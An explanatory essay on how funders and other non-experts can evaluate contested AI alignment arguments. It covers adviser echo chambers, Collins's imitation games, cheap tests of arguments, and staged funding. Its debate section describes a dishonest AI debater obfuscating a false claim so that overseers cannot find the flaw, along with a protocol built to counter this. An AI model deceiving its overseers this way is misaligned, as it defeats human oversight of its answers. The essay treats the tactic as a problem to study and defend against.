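On a "cognitive island", you have to use your own judgement of the subject to choose advisers. If your judgement is poor, you will choose people who share your mistakes, and their agreement will make you more confident. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber" and stresses that it can trap honest, careful people. For example, a funder who is slightly too ready to believe that AI will be easy to control will find optimistic advisers more sensible, and those advisers will recommend others like themselves. A funder with the opposite bias will end up with pessimistic advisers, and both funders will sincerely say that the experts agree with them.

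The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless, because only people who don't need advice can recognise a good adviser. Nguyen disagrees, because most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. If a teacher keeps giving you arguments that you hadn't considered and that you judge better than your own, you have good reason to think the teacher knows more than you do. So it makes sense for an evaluator to learn a little about alignment before choosing advisers.

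That doesn't resolve public disagreements, since people who start with different views will still trust different experts. Listening to everyone equally isn't reliable either. Nguyen cites a computer model in which this worked only if people's confidence matched how often they were right. A funder could at least let an informed critic choose some of the advisers, so that the funder's leanings don't decide the whole list.

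### Learning to talk like an expert

An evaluator can also learn a field well enough to judge its work without being able to do it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this "interactional expertise" and, according to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, equate it with fluency in the specialists' language.

Collins learned to discuss gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, by spending years among physicists who were trying to detect them. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors. In the mid-2000s, he and one of the physicists answered seven technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven said they couldn't, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

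By 2015 Collins had less contact with gravitational wave physics and wanted to know how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a second test with eight new questions and several groups of people. The table shows the marks out of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four specialists | Marks from two social scientists | Marks from Collins |
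|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another, and well above physicists from a neighbouring field. The social scientists who did the marking could hardly tell the groups apart, but Collins could, and an evaluator needs that ability. However, the test was small, and Collins designed it to assess himself.

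He also made mistakes. On one question, he was sure the specialists were all wrong, then found that his own answer was ten years out of date. He thought he could fix technical gaps like this with a few conversations, but that relearning which people the specialists took seriously would take years.

This kind of knowledge can greatly change how an evaluator judges a paper. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming that gravitational waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked specialists about it and found that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. Collins says the paper looks to an outsider like work that could win a Nobel Prize.

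An evaluator who learns alignment this way will pick up similar knowledge, but may also absorb the community's prejudices. For example, someone who has spent years with pessimists may learn which critics they ignore without learning whether those critics should be ignored.

### Seven tests and how they go wrong

An evaluator with less time than Collins can use cheaper tests. Each has a cost, and each can give the wrong result.

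| Test | Cost | How a weak argument can pass | How a sound one can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | Hours or days for each step | Its mistakes are rare | The evaluator misreads a correct step |
| A conditional summary with named cruxes | Days for the arguer, an hour for the evaluator | One claim contains the whole dispute, or a word changes its meaning | One claim needs a concept that takes weeks to learn |
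| Predictions recorded in advance | Little work, but months or years of waiting | Everyone else expected the same result | The decisive events come too late, or something unrelated happens first |
| Useful results along the way | Reviews by experts in related fields | Clever people find useful things while following a mistaken theory | The theory is useful only when complete |
| An independent translator | Months of a skilled person's time | The translator becomes a convert | Nobody suitable wants the job |
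| Exercises with answers the learner can check | Hours or weeks for each learner | The exercises teach a consistent system that doesn't describe the world | Nobody can turn the skill into exercises |
| Restating an opponent's view to the opponent's satisfaction | A few hours for both sides | The arguer is a good listener | The arguer is right but bad at understanding other people |

You can spot-check a claim without technical knowledge by asking for examples. If someone says that every space of a certain kind has a certain property, you can ask them to name the simplest such space and explain how it has the property. If someone has a theory about goal-directed AI, you can ask for one existing system that it describes and one that it doesn't. People who understand their subject usually have examples ready, while a bluffer has to invent them, which gets harder with follow-up questions.

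**A conditional summary** is more useful if the arguer also marks the cruxes and says what evidence would change their mind about each. A weak arguer can do this too, but the marked cruxes give critics something definite to attack and show the evaluator which steps to spot-check.

**Predictions** are most informative when both sides of a dispute record their probabilities for the same event. An evaluator can then see whether their probabilities differ enough to make the result worth waiting for.

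**Useful results** are stronger evidence for a disputed idea if nobody could have obtained them without it. The alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while trying to make gold, but that was no reason to believe he could make gold. Good results do show that a researcher is capable, which may justify a closer look at their stranger ideas.

**A translator** is someone from outside the arguer's circle who learns the argument and explains it in their own words. An evaluator should choose someone who doesn't yet have a strong opinion and pay them the same amount whatever they conclude. Hiring two translators who lean in opposite directions would be even better. If both describe the argument the same way, the description is probably accurate, even if they disagree about whether the argument works.

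**Exercises** can mislead when the theory itself supplies the answers. A student of astrology can calculate every planet's position correctly and still know nothing about anyone's future. Exercises are also less useful to an outsider who can't mark the answers. Anyone can check a money pump by counting the dollars, but only an insider can mark an attempt to write the *AGI Ruin* list.

Researchers could design a stronger test by describing some AI experiments to two groups and asking them to predict the results. One group would have studied the disputed theory, and the other would have spent the same time on ordinary machine learning. If the first group predicted better, the theory would probably contain some real knowledge. An outsider could mark the answers by comparing them with the published results.

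**Restating an opponent's view** is a good way to check the reply that a critic is missing context, though it is little evidence of whether the argument is sound. If a critic can state an argument so well that its author has nothing to correct, the author can't reasonably say that the critic hasn't understood the claims. An imitation game would be stricter, because the critic would have to answer new questions. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* describes Collins and Evans developing the game to study questions such as whether atheists can pass as Christians. In an alignment version, a critic and a believer would answer questions anonymously, and other believers would guess who was who. A critic who passed might still lack a tacit skill, but the believers would have to explain why the skill made no difference to the answers.

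### Why spot checks miss rare mistakes

The five checks raised an evaluator's confidence to 71% because weak arguments failed each check 40% of the time. Some weak arguments fail far less often. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. Checking five steps at random will find the bad one only 5% of the time. If every weak argument were like this, and sound arguments always passed, five passes would raise the evaluator's confidence from 20% to just 21%. The evaluator would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding the mistake.

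An evaluator is much more likely to find a flaw in an argument if they choose well which steps to check. If an informed critic correctly narrows the flaw down to one of ten steps, checking five of them will find it half the time. The critics of *AGI Ruin* have done some of this narrowing by saying which inferences they reject.

An argument can also be wrong even though each step looks fine separately, if a word such as "Goodhart" changes meaning between steps. To catch this, an evaluator can check whether the same definition fits every use of an important word.

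### Letting an opponent choose the step

AI developers face a similar problem when they have to judge a system's answer to a question that is too hard for them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a long piece of software. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first cites a library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to check the version number instead of reading the whole program.

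Asking an opponent to point out the flaw should find a single bad step in 100 much faster than random checks, as long as the opponent knows where it is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where the opponent doesn't, called the "obfuscated arguments problem". A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this had already happened in experiments without anyone planning it.

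For example, a computer can quickly establish that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. When the opponent challenges one range, the debater divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but can win only by finding a factor.

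People who distrust a long argument can be in the same position. They may have good reasons to think the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. If the rules of the discussion require them to identify the faulty step, they will always lose to a sufficiently complicated argument.

#### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate to deal with this. A "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and labels its probability as too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. The prover earns points for identifying the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors.

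A simplified round shows why obfuscation stops working. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator says that each claim is 90% likely to be true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains the difference between 100% and 90%, or 0.1 points. If it is false, they lose 0.9. Their average gain is

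$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying that 90% is too high doesn't help, because it only reverses the signs. But if all ten claims are true, an honest prover who knows this gains 0.1 points every time by saying that 90% is too low.

The estimator can therefore think that each claim is probably true and still reject the conclusion, without pointing to a particular mistake. A human evaluator can do the same. If an arguer asks which step is wrong, "I don't know, but I doubt that all ten are right" is a reasonable answer. The arguer can respond by showing that some of those doubts are too large.

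#### What the method rejects

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that their method works if the honest prover can answer every smaller claim and the argument is stable enough. They measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most ρ × ε.

In a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 20, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion. In the paper's example of a stable argument, two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the conclusion is that most are. ρ is only 4, however many studies there are, because the conclusion holds unless at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. The method guarantees an honest prover a smaller advantage as ρ increases.

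A true conclusion can therefore lose if its only support is a long, delicate chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such a chain from an obfuscated one. They also think, much as Karnofsky does, that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. But an honest prover needs just one stable way to make the case. Alignment researchers with a fragile argument could look for another that still works if some of its steps fail.

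The paper itself benefited from letting others check the details. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, and this caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

That proof is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well people would judge real debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that gave some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate. In most of this work, language models were both the debaters and the judge, and the questions came from standard datasets. The researchers could score the judges because they already knew the answers. Nobody can yet score a debate about whether superintelligent AI will kill everyone, so these results are only indirect evidence that debate would help with that question.

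### Acting while still in doubt

Evaluators often have to decide before any test has settled whether an argument is sound. A funder can reduce the cost of being wrong by paying in stages. Suppose a $1 million research project will produce benefits worth $4 million if the argument behind it is sound and nothing if it isn't, and the funder thinks the argument is 20% likely to be sound. The funder could pay for everything now, or pay $100,000 now and the rest only if the project reaches a milestone that 80% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones would reach.

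| | Pay for everything now | Pay in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $800,000 | $640,000 |
| Expected cost | $1,000,000 | $388,000 |
| Difference | −$200,000 | +$252,000 |

Staging makes a bad grant worth making, although the funder will abandon a fifth of the sound projects. It depends on a milestone that weak projects usually miss. If the milestone were "publish a report", 90% of sound and weak projects alike might reach it, and the funder should then expect to lose $190,000.

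The funder and the researchers should agree at the start on a date by which at least part of the work can be checked. They might agree that within two years, a mathematician from outside the group will be able to explain a particular step, or that a prediction about current AI systems will have come true. The researchers should help choose the date, since they know which parts will take longest. If they need secrecy, they can show the result to a reviewer both sides trust. If they say no date is reasonable, the funder can still support the project as a gamble, but only with money they can afford to lose.

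A funder can also support several projects. If ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which is 20% likely to be true, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is. Each project still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 20%. A good portfolio therefore needs projects that rely on different assumptions, and some that test the assumptions most of the others share.

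Governments can't always divide their decisions this way, because stopping only a tenth of companies from developing powerful AI would achieve little. They can start with measures that would help if the pessimists are right and cost little if they are wrong, such as monitoring AI agents and preparing a way to halt dangerous work quickly. They can also decide in advance which test results would justify going further. The pessimists will object that a clear warning may come too late or never. A government that thinks they have even a modest chance of being right should set the threshold low enough to act on an ambiguous warning.
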